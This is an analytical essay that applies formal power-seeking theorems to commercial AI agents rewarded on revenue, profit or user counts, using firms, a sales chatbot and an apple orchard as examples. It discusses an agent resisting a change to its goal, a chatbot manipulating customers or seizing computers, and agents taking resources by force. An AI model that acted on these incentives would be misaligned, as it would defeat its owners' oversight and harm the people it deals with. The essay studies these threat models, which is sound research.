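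Finally, in many decisions an agent with random desires favours keeping the desires it has. The commercial case can be worked out directly. Suppose the owner of the firm in the bad market could switch its agent from revenue to profit. After the switch, the agent would close the firm, and revenue would fall from 10 a year to 0. The agent's present goal of maximizing revenue therefore gives it a reason to prevent the switch. It would have no such reason if the new goal were the number of orders and the discounter also had the most orders.

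Gallow distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is worth pursuing. He writes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his aims, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take. Some people reply that such drawbacks would be much smaller for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something the agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes something about what the superintelligence wants.

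Knowing an agent's commercial objective tells us things that counting permutations can't. For example, a revenue maximizer has more reason to buy a machine than a profit maximizer does. The machine's price reduces profit, though depreciation may spread the reduction over several years. It affects revenue only if paying it leaves the agent unable to make other sales.

### Options that are better for every purpose

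Tarsney proves one result that does apply to revenue, profit and user counts individually. He replaces states and discounting with a finite decision tree, in which the agent's choices and chance events lead to one final outcome. The agent maximizes expected utility. Its power at any point depends on which lotteries (assignments of a probability to each outcome) it can bring about.

Under his simplest power relation, inclusion, one position is more powerful than another if it offers every lottery the other offers and at least one more. Proposition 1 shows that a random agent is then more likely than not to choose the more powerful position, though it may be indifferent. Suppose the firm's agent can close now, or wait at no cost and then choose any of the four endings, including closure. In the bad market, the profit maximizer has no preference between closing now and waiting, since it can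 wait and then close. If all 24 permutations are equally likely and the agent flips a coin to break ties, it waits with probability 21/24.

Permuted inclusion is closer to Turner and colleagues' approach. It requires only that one position offer everything the other offers once the outcomes are relabelled. Proposition 3 shows that a random agent is then at least as likely to choose the position with the larger set, but not necessarily more likely. In Tarsney's counterexample, going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6). Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Down offers more lotteries, but the odds are even because every agent that prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 goes up and every agent with the opposite preference goes down.

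Proposition 2 is the result that covers single objectives, and it requires a more demanding relation, interiority. Every lottery in the weaker position must lie strictly inside the set of lotteries that the stronger position offers, so that the stronger position allows small shifts of probability in any direction. Every agent with a non-constant utility function then strictly prefers the stronger position. The proof takes the agent's best lottery in the weaker position and moves a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. The resulting lottery is worth more to the agent and is still available in the stronger position.

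For example, suppose the firm has to stay open and the agent only partly controls which form the firm takes. With a small marketing budget, the agent can give its chosen form a 50% chance and each of the other two a 25% chance. With a large budget, those chances become 80% and 10%. The agent can also randomize among these lotteries. If the larger budget costs nothing, the expected scores are as follows.

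| Metric | Small budget | Large budget | Risk worth taking for the large budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 6.5 | 8.6 | 32% |
| Profit, original market | 0 | 1.2 | 29% |
| Profit, bad market | −1.75 | −1.3 | 26% |
| Users | 11.5 | 16.6 | 33% |

The last column illustrates another of Tarsney's points, that an agent will accept some risk to reach a position that is stronger in this sense. The revenue maximizer, for instance, would try for the large budget if the attempt had less than about a 32% chance of turning the firm straight into its worst form, the platform.

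The larger budget does better in all four rows, including profit in the bad market. This result holds for each objective and needs no prior over goals. But it treats the objectives alike, so it can't explain why one of them would lead an agent to acquire more than another would.

It also depends on the larger budget being free. Suppose that budget costs 1 a year. The profit maximizer still gains 0.2 by accepting it in the original market, but would lose 0.55 in the bad market and so declines it there. The revenue maximizer accepts it in both markets. When the reward is profit, a discounter that has paid for marketing is a different outcome from one that hasn't, so the larger budget no longer offers every outcome that the smaller one does. When the reward is revenue, the two discounters can count as the same outcome, and interiority still holds.

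Gallow thinks that in real-world decisions, two different choices generally can't lead to the same complete outcome, and the agent might care about the difference. If so, neither inclusion nor interiority can hold between the two choices unless we know that the agent's goal ignores the difference. Knowing the objective therefore helps us decide whether Tarsney's result applies.

Free resources can fail the test too. If the agent can also close the firm with certainty under either budget, that lottery lies on the edge of both sets, not strictly inside the larger one. The larger budget is then superior only by inclusion. In the bad market, the profit maximizer closes the firm under either budget, so it gains nothing from the larger one.

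Tarsney acknowledges that inclusion and interiority are very demanding, and that real agents will rarely if ever face options ranked by either. He suggests that all-purpose resources such as money, energy or computing power may come close, but calls this connection more tenuous than the one for survival or free information, because saying that resources help with every end requires a good deal of idealization.

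### Choices that power cannot rank

A looser definition of power that ranked every pair of positions would not solve this problem. Tarsney proves in Proposition 5 that no complete ranking can predict which position a random agent is more likely to choose. The ranking would have to hold for every distribution of goals that meets his conditions, and different distributions favour different kinds of power.

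His proof works for three or more outcomes, so it applies to the firm's four possible endings. Suppose chance will decide the ending, but the agent can change the odds in one of two ways. It can rule out one ending and leave the other three equally likely, or it can raise one ending's probability to 1/2 and leave the others at 1/6 each. An agent that values three endings at 1 and the fourth at 0 does better by ruling out the fourth, which gives it an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. If the agent instead values one ending at 1 and the rest at 0, it does better by raising the probability of the ending it values, which gives it 1/2 instead of 1/3.

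For any four scores, raising the chances of the best ending is better when the midpoint between the highest and lowest scores is above the average of all four. Revenue has a midpoint of 5 and an average of 4, so an agent rewarded on revenue would raise the discounter's chances. User counts have a midpoint of 10 and an average of 6.5, so an agent rewarded on users would raise the platform's. Under profit in the original market, both figures are −0.5 and the agent is indifferent. If the platform lost 9 a year instead of 3, a profit maximizer would prefer to rule the platform out. In this choice, the kind of power the agent seeks depends on whether the metric gives one ending a very high score or a very low one.

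Tarsney argues that power predicts behaviour better when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. Absolute power is the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty, and no position can have a higher expected utility for any agent. Because expected utility changes smoothly with probabilities, near-absolute power is almost as attractive. An agent might therefore accept large losses or risks to get it, unless its prospects are already very good or it would have to sacrifice too much.

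He contrasts this with a world like the present one, in which even the most powerful people have nothing close to absolute power and seeking power is usually seriously risky. He writes that in such a world, instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AI agents will do. An ordinary firm is in much the same position, since its customers can leave and its suppliers can raise their prices. The profit maximizer in the bad market can already close the firm and has no better outcome available, so full control over the firm would not help it. To do better, it would need control over its suppliers' prices or how much its customers spend.

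## How the description of the business changes the result

The firm's tally of 18 to 6 comes from describing it as having three endings in which it stays open and one in which it closes. An accountant might divide the closed ending into three: a firm in liquidation, a firm sold for its premises, and a dormant company that still has a bank account. With three closed endings, the permutations split evenly, although nothing about the firm has changed.

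In 2021 Turner and a commenter named Ofer argued over how far such choices undermine the theorems. Their main example was a commercial one.

### The sales chatbot

*MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics* (Turner, 2021) defends the theorems against the charge that they rest on subjective modelling. In the comments on this blog post, Ofer described a chatbot that does a salesperson's job. Each episode is one exchange with one customer, and the state is all the text either side has written so far.

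Ofer asked whether that text includes messages the chatbot sends after the customer has closed the browser window. If it does, the chatbot can always write another message, and every message leads to a new state. The state graph is then a regular tree, in which every state has the same number of branches and no two branches ever meet. If each state's reward is an independent draw from the same distribution, POWER (how well an agent could do from a state, averaged over many goals) is the same in every state.

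Turner agreed and saw no problem with it, because he didn't think this setting had any instrumentally convergent goals. Ofer thought that a capable enough chatbot would have some. It might manipulate or hack the customer, gain control of resources and stop anyone from interfering. Ofer then specified that the reward is the money the customer pays, possibly over a long period, and that the state gives the location of every atom in a world like ours. Some message might set off a process that takes over most of the world's computers to secure whatever counts as the customer's payments.

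Turner replied that instrumental convergence is a pattern across goals and environments, so one has to show that it applies to the environment in question. Extra capability can't create a tendency that optimal policies lack, since no policy does better than an optimal one. In Ofer's setting, nothing in the world changes which messages the chatbot can write next, so its situation has the same structure as filling a series of slots with any text the agent chooses. Turner thought it absurd that most goals would favour particular texts in that exercise, so most goals can't favour world takeover in the chatbot's case.

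Ofer answered that the claim had always been about one reward, the customer's payments, and not about most reward functions. Turner was asking whether arbitrary goals favour some messages over others, and they don't in a regular tree with independent rewards. Which messages a reward for payments favours, the question Ofer was asking, depends on how customers and banks respond to each one. The two answers are compatible, but the owner of a sales chatbot needs the one about payments.

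Ofer's scenario doesn't show that manipulation is optimal. Ofer wrote that if a world-seizing message exists, an optimal policy will either use it or use others that bring in at least as much money. Turner pointed out that this is true of every possible message, including "good morning". To show that manipulation is optimal, one would need evidence that manipulative messages are available and bring in more money than honest ones.

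The state description also limits what the owner can reward. Turner asked whether Ofer's state included the amount paid or the chatbot was just collecting agreements to buy. Suppose the product costs $100. An honest pitch persuades 30% of customers, who all keep the product. A high-pressure pitch persuades 60%, but two-thirds of them later get a refund. Per customer, the honest pitch brings in 0.3 agreements and $30 after refunds, and the high-pressure pitch brings in 0.6 agreements and $20. If the state is only the text of the sales conversation, the owner can reward agreements but not payments after refunds, and the chatbot that is optimal for agreements uses the high-pressure pitch.

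### Adding a log of past actions

Ofer first raised the problem with the example of a student who records every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the blog, two different courses of action can never lead to the same state, even when everything else turns out the same. Ofer called this "unrolling" the state graph. Paths that used to meet become separate branches, although the agent can do exactly what it could before.

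A shop with two decisions shows the effect. The agent first orders "close" or "trade", then "high price" or "low price", and after that the shop stays as it is forever. A closed shop has no prices, so the second order changes nothing there unless the shop keeps a log of orders. Without a log, the shop has three possible endings: closed, high price and low price. With a log there are four, because "closed, after ordering a high price" and "closed, after ordering a low price" are different states.

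Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. The largest of n draws then has an expected value of n/(n + 1). For an agent with a discount factor close to 1, this gives the following POWER values.

| State | Without a log | With a log |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3/4 | 4/5 |
| After "close" | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| After "trade" | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Any ending | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Without the log, trading leads to more POWER than closing and is optimal with probability 2/3. With the log, both lead to the same POWER, and each is optimal with probability 1/2. POWER still falls from one step to the next, but only because this tree ends. In an endless tree, every state has the same kind of future, so POWER is the same throughout. But an endless tree has infinitely many states, and the theorems of Turner and colleagues cover only environments with finitely many states.

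The equality also depends on how predictable the customer's answers are. Suppose one customer gives a fixed answer to each of two possible messages, while another gives one of two equally likely answers to each, and every answer leads to its own ending. POWER is 2/3 with the predictable customer but only 37/60, or about 0.62, with the other, because averaging over two answers brings the value of each message closer to the middle. This complication doesn't arise for Ofer's chatbot, because its own past messages fully determine the state.

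Now suppose the reward is revenue, and the shop earns 4 a year at the high price, 10 at the low price and nothing when closed. The agent trades at the low price with or without the log. Both closed endings score 0, so splitting "closed" in two gives the agent no new reason to choose it.

Turner made a related point about distributions of goals. If we carry the rewards over from the original shop to the logged one, both closed endings must have the same randomly drawn reward, and the probability that trading is optimal returns to 2/3. The even split appears only if the agent might care what price it told a closed shop to charge. In Turner's view, rewards that can depend on past actions are so flexible that they can easily favour any sequence of actions. He still expected instrumental convergence in practice, because the goals people actually give to agents have more structure.

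Ofer still objected that a log which influences nothing shouldn't make the thesis inapplicable. Real environments may also contain logs that nobody added on purpose. A security camera in a robot's room records what the robot does, and in a complicated physical world the whole history of actions might be recoverable from the present state. Turner replied that Ofer's log keeps recording the agent's choices even after the agent has been destroyed. A destroyed robot can no longer affect the camera's recording, so the usual argument for avoiding destruction applies in that case.

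### Dreamland

Thorstad gets a similar reversal by changing the environment instead of the record. In his Dreamland Problem, an agent can enter one of two rooms or go to Dreamland, a network of states that replaces the single shutdown state. Each state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep. The agent can move between any two of these states in one step, but it can never leave Dreamland. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room, and the theorem then implies that, for most reward functions, entering Dreamland is optimal at least as often as entering a room.

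Thorstad argues that this puts Turner and colleagues in a dilemma. They could accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then designers could easily remove the threat by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they could say that a sophisticated agent would notice that the states in Dreamland are all much alike and value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this answer, but he thinks it gives up the counting argument. If a thousand similar states are worth no more to the agent than one shutdown state, we can infer little about whether the agent will avoid shutdown from the fact that it is a single state. In the 2024 version of the argument, Thorstad adds that we would then have to discuss how agents evaluate states, and that most of Turner and colleagues' results would no longer be available.

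We can build a Dreamland for the firm by supposing that the closed firm's computer can display any of 27 screensavers and that the agent can choose among them forever. The firm now has 27 closed endings and three open ones. If each ending's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, the probability that staying open is optimal falls from 75% to 10%. An agent rewarded on revenue still runs the discounter, because none of the screensavers brings in revenue.

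The easy fix of teaching the agent about the screensavers therefore fails here. It would change the behaviour of an agent with random rewards, but not of one that counts sales. The second answer fits revenue much better, because revenue gives all 27 states the same value. This follows from the definition of revenue, not from the theorem.

Turner considered something similar in 2021, three years before Thorstad's paper. Responding to the objection that the choice of model is subjective, he asked why the single "game over" state that follows when a ghost catches Pac-Man couldn't secretly be 5 googolplex different states, in which case most reward functions would favour dying at once. In *MDPs are not subjective*, another version of the post, Turner accepts that conclusion if the premise is true. But he says the premise is false, because it implies that the agent's inputs distinguish 5 googolplex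 kinds of "game over" and that we could write rewards that treat them differently. His reply works against hidden states imagined in an existing game, but not against Thorstad's case, where the designers build the extra states and show them to the agent.

### Ledger, market or world

A firm's books are a kind of log, since bookkeepers add entries and don't normally erase old ones. Unlike in Ofer's log, no more sales are added once the firm stops trading, and this reverses the effect on the tally.

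Suppose the agent can close the firm now or trade for a year, choosing a high or low price each month, after which nothing changes. The agent maximizes its long-run average reward, and rewards for the endings are again independent draws from one continuous distribution. A summary might record only the number of low-price months, from 0 to 12. Full books also record the order of the months, giving 2¹² = 4,096 possible sequences. If the agent closed the firm, a log of its instructions would also include twelve price instructions sent after the closure.

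| What the state records | Endings after closing | Endings after trading | Probability that trading is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of low-price months | 1 | 13 | 93% |
| Every month's price while trading | 1 | 4,096 | 99.98% |
| Every instruction, even after closing | 4,096 | 4,096 | 50% |

The agent has the same influence over the firm in all three rows. If its reward is the year's revenue and closing brings in none, it also makes the same choice in all three.

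A company's accounts often omit information that the state of a Markov decision process must contain. For example, next month's sales may depend on a competitor's current price, which the accounts don't record. Adding market data such as rivals' prices, suppliers' terms and customers' habits helps to fill the gap. It also adds end states to both sides of the count, in proportions that depend on how finely someone chooses to record the data.

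Ofer's description is the most complete because it covers every atom, and it can express payments in full, including refunds, bank transfers and fraud. But if different messages always leave different physical traces, no two histories lead to the same state. As long as nothing stops the messages, the graph is again a regular tree and the count predicts nothing, so POWER is least informative under the description that best captures what a payment-seeking agent could do.

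Ofer gave an example of how much POWER can differ from commercial success. The chatbot gets a customer to start a process that hacks a bank and makes enormous payments appear, until someone at the bank notices and shuts down the compromised system. The payments stop, but the chatbot can still output new text, so its POWER in the regular tree is unchanged even though it has lost nearly all its influence over the one thing that earns it reward.

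### Which description to use

Turner replies that the agent's design and the way the task works together determine the model, so nobody can choose a description at will. Engineers decide what the agent receives as input and which actions it can take when they build it. A claim about the number of states is then a factual claim, which we can check by looking at the agent's inputs without running the agent.

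Another commenter, Adam, accepted the conclusion but said that this only moves the subjectivity to the choice of inputs and actions. Pac-Man could be modeled with just three states: the start, being caught by the ghost, and surviving indefinitely. Fleeing the ghost would then lead to no more endings than running into it. Adam thought that practical needs would limit the choice. A designer who wants good performance won't use three states, and one who wants a simple model won't include an unread blog. Reasonable models in between would probably give the same result about power-seeking.

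Turner replied that the agent's design is an empirical matter, even if it is uncertain. He said that predictions should consider the environment, the inputs and actions engineers might give the agent, and the goals people might assign in each case. He thought it plausible that the choice of inputs and actions would make little practical difference, but wasn't yet claiming so. In the firm's case, that choice changed the probability from 50% to 99.98%, so anyone who quotes such a figure for a business needs to justify the description behind it.

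A defence of one description of the business would have to start from what the software lets the agent observe and do. Suppose the agent receives a daily report of cash, stock, prices and sales, and can set prices, order goods or close the company. Two closures that produce the same report are one state for this agent, even if a liquidator would distinguish them. If older reports improve the forecast of tomorrow's sales, the latest report alone leaves out relevant information, and the designer has to add it to the state before the theorems can apply.

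The result also depends on what happens to the agent when the firm closes. If the owner switches it off, closure can be a single terminal state, which is how Turner and colleagues often represent shutdown. If the agent keeps running and its input includes its own past instructions, closure has a different ending for each sequence of instructions the agent could still send. An agent built on a language model commonly receives a transcript of its earlier messages, and under Turner's rule that transcript would be part of the state.

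For a known objective, adding detail that the metric ignores doesn't change the best action, but merging states can make the metric impossible to represent. If the model has only one state for "open", it must give the same reward to the discounter that earns 10 and the platform that earns 2, so no reward function on that model can represent the firm's revenue. A model for an agent rewarded on revenue must therefore separate any two situations that differ in present or future sales, and a model for an agent rewarded on profit must also track costs.

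## The resource model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares applied to a firm

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) models resources explicitly and considers one goal at a time, unlike the work of Turner and colleagues. An owner who knows that the agent's goal is revenue can therefore use revenue as the goal in the model. Thorstad points out that most later power-seeking theorems build on Turner and colleagues' work instead.

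Benson-Tilsen and Soares asked whether an agent would leave a part of the world alone if it didn't care what happened there. They had in mind the part where people live. For a firm, that part could be anything that holds a useful input but doesn't affect the metric.

### Regions, resources and a final score

Suppose an agent sells apples by the crate at a market. A nearby orchard has no fence or guard and enough fruit to fill 10 crates. The agent starts with only a ladder.

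The model divides the universe into a finite number of regions, here the orchard and the market. Each region has a state, such as the amount of fruit left on the trees or the number of crates sold so far. At every time step the agent chooses an action in each region. The region's present state and that action fully determine its next state.

The agent also holds resources. At each step it divides them among the regions, and it can keep some back. The resources it allocates to a region determine which actions it can take there. Picking requires the ladder, and selling requires a crate of apples. Each region then returns some resources, which may differ from those that went in. Picking returns the ladder and a full crate, while selling uses the crate up. Technology can also be a resource if some actions require a particular machine or technique, and a trading licence would work the same way.

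The run ends with an action called HALT in every region, which requires no resources. The agent's score depends only on the final states:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here Uᵢ is the utility function for region i and sᵢ is that region's final state. A strategy is a full sequence of actions and allocations. The agent chooses one with the highest score among those its resources allow. If several strategies tie, the model doesn't determine which one the agent chooses.

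In the original model, only the final state counts towards utility, although Thorstad's 2024 account adds up utility over all the time steps. Revenue builds up over time, so the market's state has to include a running total of sales. If each crate sells for $20, the utility of that state is 20 times the number of crates sold. The model has no discount factor, so a sale in the last step is worth as much as one in the first.

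Regions can affect one another only through resources. Picking apples has no direct effect on the market, but it gives the agent crates to sell there. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that such independence isn't entirely realistic.

### Null actions and cheap lunches

The agent is indifferent to a region if every state of that region has the same utility. An agent rewarded on revenue is indifferent to the orchard, because revenue is the same whether the trees are full or bare.

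A null action returns nothing that the agent didn't put in. Leaving the orchard alone is a null action, and so is burning a crate that the agent brought there. A non-null action returns at least one new resource. An action preserves resources if it returns everything the agent put in, with or without something extra.

A cheap lunch is a sequence of actions in one region in which every action preserves resources and at least one is non-null. Picking apples with a ladder is an example, because the picker still has the ladder afterwards and has gained a crate of apples. A free lunch is a cheap lunch that needs no resources, such as picking apples from the lower branches by hand.

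A cheap lunch is compatible with a plan for the other regions if, at every step, it uses only resources that the plan doesn't need elsewhere. For example, if the agent needs its ladder at the market on the first day to put up a sign, a plan to pick apples with the ladder that day is incompatible.

### What the three theorems prove

Theorem 1 applies when the agent is indifferent to a region and some cheap lunch in that region is compatible with an optimal strategy. At least one optimal strategy then includes a non-null action there.

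The theorem holds because an agent whose optimal strategy takes only null actions in the region can replace them with the cheap lunch. The agent never has fewer resources than before, so it can carry out the rest of the strategy unchanged and get the same score. A free lunch is compatible with every strategy, so if the region has one, the theorem holds whatever the agent wants in other regions.

This is a weak result. If the market is closed and the agent can't sell anything, picking all the apples is optimal, but so is leaving them on the trees.

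Theorem 2 covers cases where the resources are useful. Let u be the best score the agent can get in the other regions without any resources from this one. Suppose there is a cheap lunch in this region and a plan for the others such that:

1. The cheap lunch is compatible with the plan.
2. The cheap lunch produces all the extra resources that the plan needs, in time for each step that needs them.
3. The plan scores more than u in the other regions.

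If the agent is indifferent to this region, then every optimal strategy includes at least one non-null action there.

The proof compares two kinds of strategy. The first combines the cheap lunch with the plan. The agent can carry out both because it can spare the resources the lunch needs (condition 1) and the lunch supplies the resources the plan needs (condition 2). Because the agent is indifferent to this region, the region adds the same constant c to the score whatever happens there. The combined strategy therefore scores more than u + c.

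A strategy with only null actions in this region gains no new resources there, so the agent could do the same things elsewhere by holding back whatever it put into the region. The strategy therefore scores at most u elsewhere and at most u + c in total. The combined strategy scores higher, so no strategy with only null actions in this region is optimal.

For the apple seller, u is 0 because it has nothing to sell without the orchard. A plan to sell one crate scores 20. Theorem 2 therefore applies, and every optimal strategy includes picking apples at least once.

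The conclusion doesn't specify how the agent gets the apples. Buying a crate from the orchard's owner is also a non-null action, since it returns a crate that the agent didn't put in. Even if the agent could pick apples for free, it could buy every crate without contradicting the theorem.

### Ten crates and six customers

Benson-Tilsen and Soares set out in their introduction to argue that "intelligent rational agents will tend to seize all available resources". This interpretation is much stronger than their Theorem 2, which guarantees only one resource-producing action.

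Suppose the market has six customers, who each buy one crate for $20. Picking six crates brings in $120, and a seventh adds nothing. Every optimal strategy therefore takes at least 6 of the orchard's 10 units, but an agent that takes all 10 gets the same score as one that leaves 4 on the trees. With 12 customers, the tenth crate adds $20 just as the first did, so every optimal strategy takes all 10.

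These numbers come from calculating the revenue, not from the theorem. One could try to derive them from the theorem by dividing the orchard into smaller regions and applying it to each, but the result depends on how the orchard is divided.

| Division of the orchard | Guaranteed with 6 customers | Guaranteed with 12 customers |
|---|---|---|
| One region of 10 crates | At least 1 crate | At least 1 crate |
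| Two regions of 5 crates | At least 1 from each | At least 1 from each |
| Ten regions of 1 crate | Nothing | All 10 crates |

With ten regions and six customers, the agent can ignore any one region and still fill every order from the other nine. No single region raises the best score, so condition 3 fails for all ten, even though the agent must use at least six of them. With 12 customers, each region adds $20 to the best score and the theorem applies to all ten.

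Very small changes to the example can determine whether the agent picks the spare crates. The model puts no cost on picking or storing apples. If each crate reduced the score by even a cent, the agent would stop at six. If there were a 5% chance of a seventh customer, a seventh crate would be worth an expected $1, and the agent would pick it if it was free. The model has no chance events, but adding them is a natural extension, and it gives an agent a reason to collect more than it will probably use.

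MIRI's *New paper*, an announcement by the research institute where Soares was executive director, states more carefully than the gloss that highly capable agents nearly always try to extract resources from regions they are indifferent to, provided that the resources' usefulness outweighs the cost of extracting them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares think it implausible that the cost would be too high in the region where people live. They cite the energy available on land, where each square metre receives about 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and holds about 10⁸ joules in living matter on average. This argument about costs is empirical and doesn't come from the theorems. A firm's owner would need a similar argument about the price of each input.

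### The Bit Universe

The stronger claim holds almost exactly in a toy example that Benson-Tilsen and Soares call the Bit Universe. Each region contains m bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X, where X stands for disorder. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy. It can also spend one unit of energy to change a 0 into a 1 or a 1 into a 0. Its score is the number of 1s at the end, weighted by region.

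If the agent gives one region a weight of zero and the others positive weights, and the other regions start with at least m zeros in total, then every optimal strategy burns all or all but one of the bits in the zero-weight region.

A strategy that leaves two bits in the ignored region unburned can't be optimal. If a 0 remains outside the region, the agent could burn one of the two bits and use the energy to turn that 0 into a 1. If no 0 remains outside, the agent must have burned some outside bits, because the ignored region supplied at most m − 2 units of energy and there were at least m zeros to deal with. It could have burned one of the two surviving bits in place of an outside bit and, if necessary, used the other to set that outside bit to 1.

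The argument depends on how many zeros the other regions contain, since these correspond to the customers waiting for apples. With m = 10 and 12 zeros there, the agent has a use for every bit it can burn. If the other regions contained only six zeros, and all their other bits were already 1, it would need to burn only six bits. As in the orchard, the argument would not determine what happens to the other four.

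Giving the ignored region some weight wouldn't protect it in this universe. The agent would still leave at most one 0 there, because it could burn one 0 to turn another into a 1. It might also burn some of the region's 1s to create 1s in regions with higher weights. But it may do better to burn a 0 in a higher-weighted region instead, since a 0 adds nothing to the score.

### Where revenue, profit and user counts fit

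Revenue fits the model easily when the input is free. The market's final state records total sales, and the orchard affects the score only through the crates it supplies. If the agent can make at least one more sale with the orchard's apples than without them, the conditions of Theorem 2 hold.

Profit is harder to represent because the agent may spend money in one region and earn it in another. Regions affect one another only through resources, so the market's state can't record a payment made at the orchard. Calculating a single profit figure therefore requires treating cash as a resource. Sales return cash to the agent, and purchases use it up. At the end, the agent deposits the remaining cash in an extra region that serves as a ledger, whose utility is the amount deposited. This measures cash flow rather than profit unless the agent can also deposit unsold goods and machines at their accounting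 values.

If the apples are free, Theorem 2 also applies to profit. Without the orchard, the agent can deposit only its starting cash, but one crate adds $20. With six customers and no costs, an agent rewarded on either revenue or profit takes at least six crates.

One could instead record spending as a negative utility, equal to the amount spent, in the region where it happens. Total profit would still be correct, but the agent would no longer be indifferent to that region, so Theorem 2 wouldn't apply.

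User counts can fail condition 3. Suppose the agent is rewarded on the number of residents with an account at its shop, and all 6,000 people in the town already have one. The count can't rise any further, so no plan for the other regions can score more than u. Theorem 1 still allows the agent to pick apples, since doing so doesn't lower its score, but nothing requires it to. If only 5,000 people had accounts and free samples would persuade some of the rest, condition 3 would hold. It would also hold if the metric were active users and some of the 6,000 would stop coming without apples, because the agent would then need more resources to keep the count where it was.

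### When the agent has to pay first

Suppose the agent pays a grower $5 for a crate and sells it for $20 the next day. The payment returns a crate but not the $5, so it doesn't preserve resources. Every step in a cheap lunch must return what the agent put into it, so this purchase can't be part of one, even though the agent profits from the resale.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares give solar panels as an example of a cheap lunch, since panels take a lot of energy to produce but later generate that much energy themselves. The definition as written excludes this example too, unless a single time step covers both producing the panels and recovering the energy.

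Whether the launderette's refit is a cheap lunch depends on the length of a step. The refit costs $25,000 in the first year and brings in $17,000 in each of the next four. If one step lasts five years, it is a cheap lunch, because the agent puts in $25,000 and gets back $68,000 within the step, but if each step is a year, it isn't, because the agent loses $25,000 in the first step. The refit is compatible with the rest of the business only if the agent has no other use for the $25,000 in the meantime.

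The strict definition keeps the proofs simple, because an agent that never has fewer resources than before can always continue with the rest of its strategy. A looser definition could let the agent run its resources down, as long as they came back before the rest of the strategy needed them. The combined strategy would still be feasible at every step, and the proof of Theorem 2 would work in the same way. This version would cover the solar panels, though Benson-Tilsen and Soares don't state or prove it.

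In the model, revenue and profit would also differ as rewards. An agent rewarded on revenue may have cash to spare, while an agent rewarded on profit has a use for every dollar, because each dollar it keeps adds to the profit on the ledger.

### An agent that cares a little about the orchard

Theorem 3 extends the result to an agent that isn't indifferent to the region. Let Δ be the difference between the region's highest and lowest utility, the most that anything done there could matter to the agent. Conditions 1 and 2 stay the same, but the plan must now score more than u + Δ in the other regions. Every optimal strategy then includes at least one non-null action in the region.

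The proof changes only slightly. At worst, the combined strategy can leave the region in its least valued state when a strategy with only null actions would have left it in its most valued state. The combined strategy is still better if the plan's advantage elsewhere is greater than Δ.

Suppose the owner reduces the apple seller's score for damage to the orchard. With six customers, the plan is worth up to $120 and u is 0, so Theorem 3 applies when Δ is below 120.

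| Penalty | Δ | Does Theorem 3 apply? | Optimal number of crates |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Yes | 6 to 10 |
| $10 for each crate | 100 | Yes | 6 |
| $100 once, for the first crate | 100 | Yes | 6 to 10 |
| $15 for each crate | 150 | No | 6 |
| $150 once, for the first crate | 150 | No | 0 |

The threshold is sufficient but not necessary for the agent to take something. With a penalty of $15 per crate, the theorem doesn't apply, but the agent still gains $5 from each of the six sales. A single penalty of $150 has the same Δ and stops the agent from taking any crates. The penalty per crate protects the spare fruit better, while the single penalty gives the agent no reason to hold back once it has taken the first crate.

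Thorstad considers the results for indifferent agents plausible but unsurprising, and compares the agents' indifference to his own towards the coffee beans he grinds every morning. He thinks a general argument about dangerous AI has to cover agents that care about people. He adds that designers could give the region where people live a large weight, and the agent would then move resources into it from elsewhere.

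The theorems apply more readily to an agent with a purely commercial reward than to the agents he has in mind. An agent rewarded only on revenue puts no weight on the orchard, because revenue doesn't depend on it. The owner can change that only by adding something to the metric.

Thorstad also suggests multiplying an act's utility by the probability that people would not judge it a moral catastrophe, or excluding acts for which that probability is too low. An owner might adapt this to ordinary theft by using the probability that people would find the act acceptable. Multiplying wouldn't stop the apple seller, because even at a probability of 1%, the $120 from taking six crates would count as $1.20, more than the $0 it gets by leaving the orchard alone. Excluding acts below some minimum probability would stop it.

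### Trade and force

Benson-Tilsen and Soares also say that, under their model, an agent trades and cooperates only while this brings it more than taking resources by force or other means. This isn't one of their theorems, but it follows from the assumption that the agent chooses the highest-scoring strategy, provided both options are available and the agent knows what each would bring.

Suppose the orchard's owner appears and offers to sell six crates a month for a year at $5 each, enough for the six customers who come each month. If the agent instead takes the 10 crates of fruit now on the trees, the owner will put up a fence and supply nothing more. Trading brings in $1,440 in revenue over the year and $1,080 in profit. Taking the fruit brings in $200 in revenue, all of it profit, so both a revenue maximizer and a profit maximizer will trade.

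Suppose the agent could seize the orchard permanently and pick six crates a month at no cost. Its monthly profit would rise from $1,080 to $1,440, but its revenue would stay at $1,440. A profit maximizer would therefore have a reason to prefer force, but a revenue maximizer with enough cash to pay the owner would not. The revenue maximizer would have a reason if force got it more apples to sell. For example, if the orchard yielded 10 crates a month, 10 customers wanted them and the owner would sell only six, seizing the orchard would raise its monthly revenue to $2,400.

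The claim about force was a reply to writers who had argued that trade and cooperation are useful for almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept this only when trade is the easiest way to get resources. They consider it reasonable to assume that trade is easiest for a machine that isn't much more powerful than humanity.

Comparative advantage shows that two countries can both do better by trading than by doing without trade, even if one produces everything faster. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*, Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in which one country produces both hot dogs and buns faster than another. Trade cuts the faster country's work from 26 hours to 25 and the slower country's from 50 to 45. But this doesn't show that the faster country gains more from trading than it would from taking the other's land. If the land would save it more than the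 one hour that trade saves, after subtracting the work of taking it, the faster country has no selfish reason in this example to keep trading.

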